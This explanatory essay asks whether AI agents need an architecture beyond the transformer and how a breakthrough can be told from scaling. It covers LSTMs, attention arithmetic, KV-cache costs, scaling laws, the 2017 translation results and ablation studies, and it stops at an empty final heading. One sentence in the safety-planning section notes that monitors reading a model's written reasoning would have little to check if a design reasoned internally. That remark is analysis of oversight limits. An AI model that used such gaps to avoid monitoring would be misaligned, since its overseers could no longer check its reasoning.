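# Whether AI agents need a successor to the transformer, and how to tell an architectural breakthrough from scaling

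## The transformer, its possible successors and open-ended agentic work

The transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences, especially text. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 for machine translation, and it has since spread to chatbots, image generators, robotics and biology. Most leading general-purpose AI models now use it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

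Some researchers expect larger and better-trained transformers to take over the long, loosely specified work that people do in offices and laboratories, while others think such work needs another invention as important as the transformer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and about to leave the company, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots). *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the article that quotes him in the news site Transformer, also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

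### From recurrent networks to attention

Before 2017, the usual tool for language was the recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. That list has to hold everything about the earlier words that later predictions depend on. Simple recurrent networks can in principle keep a clue there indefinitely, but in practice they failed to learn the connection when the clue was far from the word it helped predict. *Understanding LSTM Networks* (colah, 2015) gives the example of a text that mentions growing up in France and much later reaches "I speak fluent", where the next word depends on the earlier mention of France.

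The standard remedy was long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state, which colah likens to a conveyor belt running through the whole text. Small learned filters, the gates, control what stays on the belt. At each word the forget gate produces a number between 0 and 1 for every entry in the cell state, the input gate does the same for a list of candidate additions, and the update is

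new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidates.

An output gate then sets how much of the cell state passes into the network's output. Suppose one entry of the cell state records the gender of the current subject, so that later pronouns agree with it. When a new subject appears, the forget gate for that entry can drop towards 0 while the input gate adds the new gender.

The LSTM still works word by word. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the new design, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To work out what "bank" means, a recurrent network has to pass information through every word between "bank" and "river", and the more such steps a decision takes, the harder it is to learn. Working in sequence also makes poor use of the chips that train neural networks, which do thousands of calculations at once, because a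 recurrent network cannot start on word 500 before it has finished word 499.

Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention and removed the recurrence, so information no longer had to pass through a chain of steps to get from one word to another. Its attention layer compares each position in the text directly with the others and takes a weighted mix of their contents. For every word, the layer uses learned weights to compute three vectors (lists of numbers) called the query, key and value. The query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what information the word can provide, and the value is the content the word passes on when another word's query matches its key.

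When a model that writes from left to right processes "The river bank flooded", the position of "bank" can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so it cannot use "flooded". The layer multiplies the query of "bank" with each of the keys of "The", "river" and "bank", entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the three sums are 0, 6 and 2 (invented numbers) and each key has four entries, the layer divides each sum by √4 = 2, which gives scores of 0, 3 and 1. Without this division, long vectors would tend to produce very large scores, which slow learning. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score, giving 1, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total, 23.8, to give weights of about 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. The new representation of "bank" is the sum of the three words' values, each multiplied by its weight, so most of it now comes from "river".

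With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d for the number of entries in a key, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The original model ran eight such comparisons in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned weights, followed by a small ordinary network that processes each position separately. A transformer is a stack of many of these layers. During training, a chip can process all positions at once because no position's result depends on another's result from the same layer.

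### What attention costs

A text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) has on the order of n² pairs of positions, and attention scores every pair it is allowed to use. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the work. *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?* (Toews, 2023) gives the example of going from 32 to 64 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that the computation grows as n²·d for an attention layer and n·d² for a recurrent layer, where d here is the model's width, meaning the length of the vector that represents each token. Attention takes less computation than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than d, as sentences for translation nearly always did.

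For some years it hardly mattered that the computation for comparing positions grows with the square of the text's length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula in which these comparisons take as much computation as the rest of the network only when the number of tokens reaches about 12 times the model's width. The paper's own experiments mostly used texts of 1,024 tokens. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, such as Meta's Llama-3-70B, the formula gives about 98,000 tokens. Frontier models now accept a million, according to *MosaicKV* (2026), a paper on compressing their memory.

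Memory is the other cost. A transformer writes one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing their keys and values at every step, the system stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works out the size for Llama-3-70B. Each token leaves a key and a value in each of 80 layers, for 8 heads (parallel comparisons) of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number:

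2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

That makes 42 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is more than four Nvidia H100 chips can hold. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes.

The chip must also reload the whole cache for every token the model generates. *KV Admission* (2025) distinguishes this bottleneck from the quadratic cost of processing the prompt. *MosaicKV* reports that for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, attention takes 84.7% of the time per token at a length of 128,000 tokens and 97.9% at a million. Newer forms of attention share or compress the keys and values. Storage per token differs by a factor of up to 12 among the six models Singh compares, but in all of them the total cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

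An LSTM's state is the same size after a million words as after ten. This makes it efficient, but it also means the network loses information. A transformer can look up any token still in its cache, while a recurrent network can use only the information its state has retained through repeated updates. Many proposals for changing or replacing attention try to combine efficient memory with accurate lookup. The independent writer gwern, who catalogued dozens of them, judged in mid-2023 that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches.

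### Pretraining, post-training and scaling laws

The architecture determines which calculations a network performs. Training sets the weights, or parameters, used in those calculations, and it has two broad stages.

In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, measured on text it has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on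 OpenAI's own test text and its successor GPT-4 at about 0.91.

Post-training turns the resulting base model into a usable system. Much of it is now reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person or another model scores the attempts, and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever earned high scores. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, came out of this. Those steps add greatly to what a model can do and do nothing to its pretraining loss, a limitation of the measure that Mint's *Explained* relays from Pachocki. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-5 even used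 less pretraining compute (arithmetic operations) than the model before it, by an estimate of the research group Epoch AI that appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Scaling laws connect loss to resources. The usual form is

L = L∞ + a·C^(−α),

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, a is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves of this type, without the floor, and found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute and 0.076 for the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss through compute alone would take roughly a million times as much of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models whose slope can change from one regime to another, so a long extrapolation is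 a bet.

The exponent gives a way to distinguish a breakthrough from incremental progress. A trick that makes training three times as efficient gives the same threefold saving at every scale. If a new design instead raised the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 and started out level with the old one, its advantage would grow with scale. After a thousandfold growth in compute, the old design would need about four times as much compute as the new one to match it, and after a millionfold growth about sixteen times as much. A change is a breakthrough if its advantage grows in this way or if it makes a new class of tasks learnable at all. More compute, better data and savings by a fixed factor are incremental progress, even when their combined effect is large.

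### Four degrees of change

Proposals for the next architecture differ in how much of the transformer they keep. Those that change a single component keep nearly all of it. In grouped-query attention, for instance, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which cuts Llama-3-70B's key-value cache to an eighth of the size and changes little else.

A hybrid keeps attention in some layers and replaces it in the rest with a mechanism that needs less compute, often a modern relative of the recurrent network. Whether a hybrid counts as a transformer is partly subjective, since a few attention layers may still do most of the long-range lookup.

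An architecture that replaces attention is a successor in the strict sense, because looking up stored past tokens is no longer the main way information moves through the sequence. As Toews describes it, the usual aim is a function that matches the transformer's abilities but needs compute that grows more slowly than the square of the sequence length.

The remaining possibility is a new way of learning, which can mean a new training objective or weights that keep changing during use. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses a new objective, learning to predict a compressed, abstract version of its data instead of the next word or pixel. Despite its name, JEPA doesn't require a particular kind of network, so a transformer could do the predicting. The weights of the models people use today stop changing when training ends, and *Transformer* describes them as "frozen in time".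 Continual learning would keep updating them, whether or not the model used attention.

People use the word "paradigm" for all four of these changes. Some of the sceptics whom the publication Transformer covers blame the structure of language models and others blame the way developers train them, but both groups oppose "the current paradigm". When the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever speaks of a return from an age of scaling to an "age of research", he could mean any of the four. This ambiguity makes predictions hard to score. For example, reasoning models came from a training method and did not require a new architecture. Someone who said in 2023 that AI needed a new paradigm could cite them as proof, as could someone who said that transformers would be enough.

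How much an architecture changes doesn't determine how important the advance is. A replacement for attention that cut computation by a fixed third would make the new architecture a successor to the transformer, but the progress would be incremental. A new training method could be a breakthrough even if the model still used the transformer architecture from 2017.

### Open-ended agentic work

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. Its work is open-ended when it meets three conditions. The work is long enough that the agent has to choose its own subgoals. Nobody could write a test beforehand that would distinguish a right result from a wrong one. And the agent has to learn on the job, because what it finds out in the first week should change how it works in the fifth.

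Launching a company's product in a new country has all three. The agent would have to split the goal into parts, find distributors, set a price, and perhaps discover from the first hundred customers that the price was wrong or that they use the product for something else. Even sales figures a year later would only partly show whether the plan was good. Correcting a misspelled variable name in a short program has none of them, because it takes a minute, the program runs or fails, and there is nothing to learn.

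A task can be hard without being open-ended. OpenAI's models have answered long-standing open questions in mathematics, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports, and these are harder than anything in most office jobs. But a proof is either valid or not, so reinforcement learning has a clear result to score. Pachocki discusses how to extend the method from easily checked domains to longer tasks in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, a 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk.

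Many real tasks lie somewhere in between. Theo Browne, a reviewer quoted in Willison (2026), asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. That is a long job with no answer key, though it may not require much lasting learning. Two hours in, the model had stopped to ask which of two file names to use for some video clips. It could have stopped because of its architecture, its training or just its instructions, and we can't tell which from the anecdote.

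The transformer's design affects open-ended agentic work fairly directly. Because the model's weights are fixed during a task, an agent has to keep whatever it learns either in its context, which takes more compute to process with every step, or in notes that it saves and rereads. Longer contexts, better notes and regular retraining may be an adequate substitute for learning on the job, or they may only postpone the problem.

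### The two questions and who needs the answers

Can AI do open-ended agentic work with the transformer, given more compute, more data and better training, or does it need a successor? How could researchers recognize a successor before benchmark results revealed it? Answering one question does not answer the other, because a new design could replace the transformer by costing less, even if the transformer could have done the same work.

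Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether a new invention is needed. If the present design is enough, forecasters can extend the trends in compute and investment and debate how steep they will be. If something is missing, they also have to estimate how long it will take to invent, which the trends don't show, and allow for a jump in progress when it arrives. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or speeds up dramatically. They say shortages of data and energy could slow it, while AI that accelerates AI research could speed it up. A needed invention that doesn't arrive, or one that arrives suddenly, would widen this range further in both directions.

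Safety planners care more about how much warning they get. Acting early on thin evidence can lock in useless or harmful rules, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Benchmark results come late because developers need a model before they can run the tests. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could set off an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that they will not cross until monitoring catches up. A successor could also weaken existing safeguards. Rules that use training compute as a measure of danger would understate the risk of a design that gets more out of each operation, and monitors that check a model's written reasoning would have little to check if the new design reasoned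 in internal numbers instead of words.

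## What could be seen of the transformer's importance in 2017 to 2020

The transformer is the obvious case for testing whether a breakthrough can be recognized early, because its importance is now beyond dispute and the documents from its first years are still available. Anyone who knows the outcome will find signs of it in June 2017, so each sign needs checking against the other designs of those years, some of which looked about as promising at the time.

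### The translation results of June 2017

Vaswani and colleagues posted their paper on 12 June 2017. They tested the transformer mainly on translation from English into German and French, and measured the results in BLEU, the field's usual automatic score. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. A program takes the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the machine's version and works out what share of each also occurs in the human one. The four shares, p₁ to p₄, go into

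BLEU = 100 × brevity factor × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where the brevity factor is 1 unless the machine's version is shorter than the human one.

Suppose the human translator wrote "the river flooded the old town" and the machine wrote "the river flooded the ancient town". Five of the machine's six words match, as do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of about 54. The translation is good, but one synonym has lowered its score from 100 to 54. Some of this evens out over the thousands of sentences in a test set, but it is still hard to say what difference a reader would notice from a gain of two points.

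The larger of the two transformers in "Attention Is All You Need" scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier system, after 3.5 days of training on eight chips. On English-to-French it scored 41.8, half a point above the previous best. Both earlier records were set by ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, while the transformer was a single network. The French result is less certain because the paper gives 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the running text, which would put the transformer behind two of the ensembles.

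### Score or training cost

"Attention Is All You Need" estimates each system's training compute by multiplying training time, number of chips and the assumed speed of each chip. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The smaller one trained for twelve hours, used a seventh as much compute, and scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, higher than any earlier system. The best earlier single network had used six times as much compute as the smaller transformer, and the best ensemble 23 times as much.

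On French, by contrast, the small transformer scored 38.1, below every earlier system in the comparison. The large one beat the best single network with a fifth of its compute and the best ensemble with about a fiftieth. The transformer therefore used between 5 and 50 times less compute, depending on the language and the system it was compared with. The higher figures overstate its advantage, because ensembles use compute inefficiently. Those in the table used about eight times as much compute as their single versions and gained between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

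Even so, the saving in training compute was the better clue, because tricks that have little to do with the architecture can produce part of a two-point lead much more easily than a fivefold saving. When Vaswani and colleagues switched off dropout, a standard method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, their small model lost 1.2 points on a development set. It lost half a point without label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming too sure of its answers, and any network can use both methods.

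The transformer's saving came from dropping word-by-word processing, so it would grow as chips did more calculations at once and as texts got longer, whereas a fixed saving would have been incremental progress. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Vaswani and colleagues saw this in 2017. The reviewer called the approach "quite strikingly different" and explained that it removed a serial bottleneck in training, then mentioned the record scores as a bonus.

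The paper also reports a less famous result on parsing, the task of recovering a sentence's grammatical structure. With 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, a transformer scored 91.3 out of 100. A recurrent network of the kind used for translation scored 88.3 on the same data, and the best specialised parser scored 91.7. This hinted that the transformer could be useful beyond translation, though the evidence came from only one extra task.

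In "Attention Is All You Need", sevenfold more compute raised the transformer's score by 1.1 points on German and 3.7 on French, so it was clearly still improving with size. But two sizes were too few to establish a scaling trend, and nobody had trained the older designs at matching sizes on the same data.

### Old parts and rival designs

Most of the transformer's parts already existed in 2017, so anyone who judged it by its new ideas would have underrated it. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation network, which let it use every source word as it produced the translation. By 2016, other researchers had built LSTMs that attended to earlier words of the same text, and Ankur Parikh and colleagues had built a model without recurrence that compared pairs of sentences. Vaswani and colleagues cite this work and claim only that,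 as far as they knew, their model was the first to turn one sequence into another using attention alone.

Several other groups tried to get rid of recurrence by using convolution, an operation borrowed from image recognition. Each position combines information from its neighbours, which also lets a chip process all positions at once. ByteNet, from October 2016, was designed to translate in linear time. "Can Active Memory Replace Attention?", also from 2016, introduced the Extended Neural GPU, an active-memory model. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, researchers at Facebook released ConvS2S, which scored 25.16 on German against 24.6 for GNMT, Google's recurrent system, with less than half the compute.

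ConvS2S therefore had nearly all the features that later seemed to show the transformer's importance. It used no recurrence, trained in parallel, and scored better than the standard recurrent system with less computation. Its margins were smaller than the transformer's, but an observer relying on a checklist of these features would have wrongly identified ConvS2S as a breakthrough in May, then correctly identified the transformer as one in June. None of the three convolutional designs became the standard for language.

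In theory, the architectures differed in how many steps information needs to travel between two words. That number grows in proportion to the distance between the words in ConvS2S and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet, but stays constant in the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues expected these short paths to make distant connections easier to learn. They conceded that averaging over many positions blurs the result, but hoped their parallel attention operations would offset this. Readers in 2017 had no measurement of how much the shorter paths mattered for long texts.

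The inventors' choices were not much of a guide either. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight, had co-written the Extended Neural GPU paper. Noam Shazeer, another, had led a January 2017 paper on the mixture of experts, a network that runs only a few of its many specialist parts for each word. Attached to LSTMs, it scored 26.03 on German, more than ConvS2S, and it later became a common component of large transformers. In 2018 Kaiser and Jakob Uszkoreit helped propose the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, but it did not displace the original.

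### GPT-1 and BERT

Until June 2018, the evidence concerned translation and a little grammar. That month OpenAI released GPT-1, a transformer pretrained on thousands of books. It then needed only brief further training for each of a range of tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Google's BERT followed in October. It learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides and set records on eleven language tasks.

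However, the architecture and the training method had changed at the same time. ELMo, released in February 2018, used LSTMs pretrained on plain text and also set records on several tasks, so pretraining clearly helped recurrent networks too. The GPT-1 paper roughly separated the two effects by putting an LSTM through the same training procedure. The LSTM's average score across the paper's tasks was 5.6 points lower than the transformer's. This experiment isolated the effect of architecture better than the translation tables did, since the data and method stayed the same, but it covered only one model size and a fairly simple LSTM.

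### The comparison of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues published the missing curves in January 2020. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web pages, about 23 billion tokens, with the same context length. They plotted the loss against the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into vectors. They also broke the loss down by token position, which shows how well a model predicts the tenth token of a text compared with the thousandth.

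The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a text as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. An LSTM's predictions stopped improving after fewer than a hundred tokens, while a transformer's kept improving through the whole context. Each transformer's loss fell as a power law in the token's position. It fell more steeply in larger models, so they made better use of the same preceding text. The average gap between the two designs widened as the models grew.

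This result is more significant than another leaderboard win because the breakdown by position located the transformer's advantage in connections between distant words, as the 2017 argument had predicted. The breakdown also suggested that the advantage would grow with both longer texts and larger models, which distinguishes a breakthrough from a fixed gain in efficiency.

Other results in the same paper help show how unusual the improvement from LSTM to transformer was, since most other design changes had little effect. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss moved by only a few percent. They also tested recurrent Universal Transformers, which did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters and slightly worse with the same compute.

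The comparison has limitations. It matches models by parameters rather than compute, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain. It tests LSTMs but not LSTMs with attention, which were the transformer's actual competitors in 2017. By 2020 researchers had also spent two and a half years refining transformers, while interest in LSTMs had declined.

### Was it a jump?

Whether an advance like this counts as a sudden jump depends on the measure. The best-known measure comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the group's definition of a discontinuity's size as "how many years of progress at usual rates happened at once". If a record had been rising by one point a year and a new invention added five points overnight, the discontinuity would be about five years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous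 progress investigation* describes a search that began with around ninety suggested cases, including the cotton gin. The group ended up with 37 trends and found ten events that each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

The scores and dates of the systems in the 2017 paper can be used to estimate roughly how long it would have taken, at the earlier rate of progress, to match the transformer's gain over the best earlier system. Dividing the gain by that rate gives the following:

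| Earlier systems | Their progress in BLEU | Transformer's gain | Time the gain would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, single networks | 24.6 (September 2016) to 26.03 (January 2017) | 2.37 | 7 months |
| German, ensembles | 26.30 (September 2016) to 26.36 (May 2017) | 2.04 | 23 years |
| French, single networks | 39.2 (June 2016) to 40.56 (January 2017) | 1.24 | 6 months |
| French, ensembles | 40.4 (June 2016) to 41.29 (May 2017) | 0.51 | 6 months |

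The 23-year figure is unreliable because it rests on a difference of 0.06 points between two papers. In the other three rows, the transformer's gain equaled about half a year of progress on the earlier trend, and one to five months of that time had already passed since the previous record. Trends drawn through two points are weak evidence, and a longer series might change the figures. But on these data, the most important architecture of the period barely shows up as a discontinuity in the benchmark it was built to improve.

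Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) held a written debate on the general question of how abruptly AI will advance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expects smooth progress in anything that many people are trying hard to improve. He argues that a slightly worse system will come before any extremely capable one and will already have a large effect. In his view, sudden changes happen mostly in qualities that nobody was optimizing. He explains the standard counterexample, the leap from chimpanzees to humans, by noting that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a technological civilization, whereas AI developers do aim for usefulness.

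Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that this makes its effects gradual. By his account, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second predicted protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky argues that one can always find precursors in hindsight, but that people at the time could not have used them to predict the final system. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano says that Yudkowsky still overestimates the size of AlphaGo's jump.

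Christiano saw the transformer as a modest step from earlier work, roughly an LSTM with attention with the LSTM removed. But he read its translation results as about a hundredfold reduction in compute for German and a tenfold reduction for French, and admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view. He expected such gains to shrink as a field grows, until a single clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in compute would be a surprise. Yudkowsky expected more advances as large as the transformer. He also suspected that older designs scaled up to the size of GPT-1 would have stopped improving. Christiano answered that almost any method fails far beyond the scale its developers tuned it for, unless they keep adjusting it.

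The 2020 curves favour Yudkowsky on this last point, at least for the LSTM of the time. Christiano's answer has since gained some support, because *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM scales along power laws much as transformers do.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the height of a system's performance curve is distinguished from its slope. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the crux as whether early general AI would improve mainly because existing systems move up their curves or because new systems have steeper ones. In a reply on the same page, Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the one before. By that standard, the transformer was a small step up in 2017. Its importance lay in its slope, which can't be measured by counting how many years of progress an invention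 gains on the day it appears.

### The signs at each date

In June 2017, an observer could see that the transformer scored moderately better than earlier models, used much less compute, and had produced one promising result outside translation. Its structure also gave a reason to expect the compute saving to grow. This evidence justified close attention but not confidence, because a weaker version of the same case could have been made for ConvS2S a month earlier.

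By October 2018 the transformer had spread from translation to a dozen or so other language tasks, and GPT-1 had outperformed an LSTM trained the same way. Betting on the transformer was reasonable by then, although much of the improvement on those tasks could still have come from pretraining.

The first public evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with scale came in January 2020, four months before the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 made it widely apparent.

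Most of that delay was avoidable. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, training a model of 100 million parameters on their usual schedule takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost exactly what the English-to-German ConvS2S ensemble required in 2017. A large laboratory could have trained a matched series of LSTMs and transformers, and measured their loss at each token position, within months of the original transformer paper.

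## Controlled experiments on how much an architecture contributes

To isolate what an architecture contributes, researchers train an old and a new design on the same data at several sizes, tune each separately, and compare how much compute they need to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the old design's compute divided by the new one's. If the old design needs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10¹⁷, the gain is 3.

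### The gain as a function of compute

The ratio may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new design trained with C/f(C) operations does as well as the old design trained with C. If f is constant, the new design reduces the operations needed by the same factor at every scale. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a figure measured at one scale doesn't hold at another.

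An invented example shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Suppose the old design's loss is

L = 1.9 + 2 × (C / 10¹⁷)^(−0.06),

where 1.9 is the floor. One new design keeps the exponent of 0.06 but gets three times as much out of each operation. Another has an exponent of 0.08 and happens to be level with its rival at 10¹⁷ operations.

| Compute spent on each design | Loss, old design | Loss, fixed saving | Loss, steeper exponent | Compute the old design needs to match the steeper one |
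|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 3.90 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 3 times as much |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.82 | 3.70 | 3.67 | 3.8 times |
| 10²⁰ | 3.22 | 3.14 | 2.98 | 30 times |
| 10²³ | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.52 | 300 times |

A test run only at 10¹⁷ would show a gain of 3 for both designs. Doubling the compute separates them by less than 0.03, a difference that a badly chosen learning rate could hide. With a million times as much compute, one design's gain is still 3, while the other's has grown to 300.

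If the old design has exponent α, the new one has exponent β and they share a floor, the gain f is proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where C is the old design's compute. Here that is C^0.25, so f grows by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in C. The same formula can be used to compare real experiments that cover different scales.

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, began with ablation experiments. In each one, they changed one component of a transformer back to an older version and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

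Most components contributed little. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, improved results by a factor of 1.17. Rotary position encoding, which represents the order of the words, gave a factor of 1.44 over the method in the 2017 transformer. Common schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%. The larger gains came from AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights, with a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, and from rescaling the numbers before each operation instead of after it, with a factor of 1.87.

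Multiplying such figures together overstates the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components in roughly their 2017 form. The separate ablations implied that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves gave a figure of 1.33. Individual training runs gave 2.7, so the choice of method matters too. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one component alone overstates its value if it was developed to fit the others.

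Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a similar test on a larger model, a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and a faster way of computing attention gave a combined gain of about 3.5. That is higher than the 1.33 measured for a different set of changes, but far below the thousands that people quote for a decade of progress.

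### The gap between the LSTM and the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on web text: modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the estimated floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 of the floor.

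The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Its advantage over the retro transformer grows by a factor of only about 1.1. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the components added after 2017 have a minimal effect on scaling, while the switch from LSTM to transformer changed the slope.

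This supports the 2020 result of Kaplan and colleagues, but with models matched by compute instead of parameter count. The final experiments took only three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

To test the LSTM fairly, Gundlach and colleagues followed a strong recipe from 2017 and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They also checked that two layers did worse than one, and switched off dropout after finding that it hurt performance. Researchers took years to find the best way to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues admit that they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

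Two of their settings probably matter as well. The texts were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found the transformer's advantage in the later tokens of much longer texts, so the experiment may understate that advantage. But training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM's history, which may have kept the LSTM from learning connections it could otherwise have learned.

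A modernized LSTM does much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* covered 672 training runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than an ordinary transformer for the same compute throughout. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, a company with a stake in the design, and the comparison used a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. Still, the result means that Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's lead over the LSTM of the 2010s, not a limit on what recurrent networks can do.

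### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

The largest of these transformers took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to about 65,000 times as many operations, 1.3 × 10²², which is their figure for a notable model of 2023.

At that scale, they estimate a 3,360-fold total gain since the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. Most of this last factor is an assumed doubling from mixture of experts. They took that figure from other people's work because mixture of experts is hard to test in small models.

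The change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data has nothing to do with architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that the two should grow at the same rate. The mistake wasted little compute at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but increasing amounts at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice, and they acknowledge that for many models nobody knows whether they did.

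Because the gains multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit among them. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the curve's coefficient fixed instead. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so that finding is much more certain than the total.

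Anson Ho, in a newsletter from Epoch AI, found an earlier version of the paper suggestive but was wary of "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The slopes could change at larger scales, and a straight line fitted to tiny models would not show this. The results nearer the measured range offer some reassurance, since at 2017 levels of compute the fitted lines give the transformer a gain of about 77, not far above the 10 to 50 that Josephson reports for large models.

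### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

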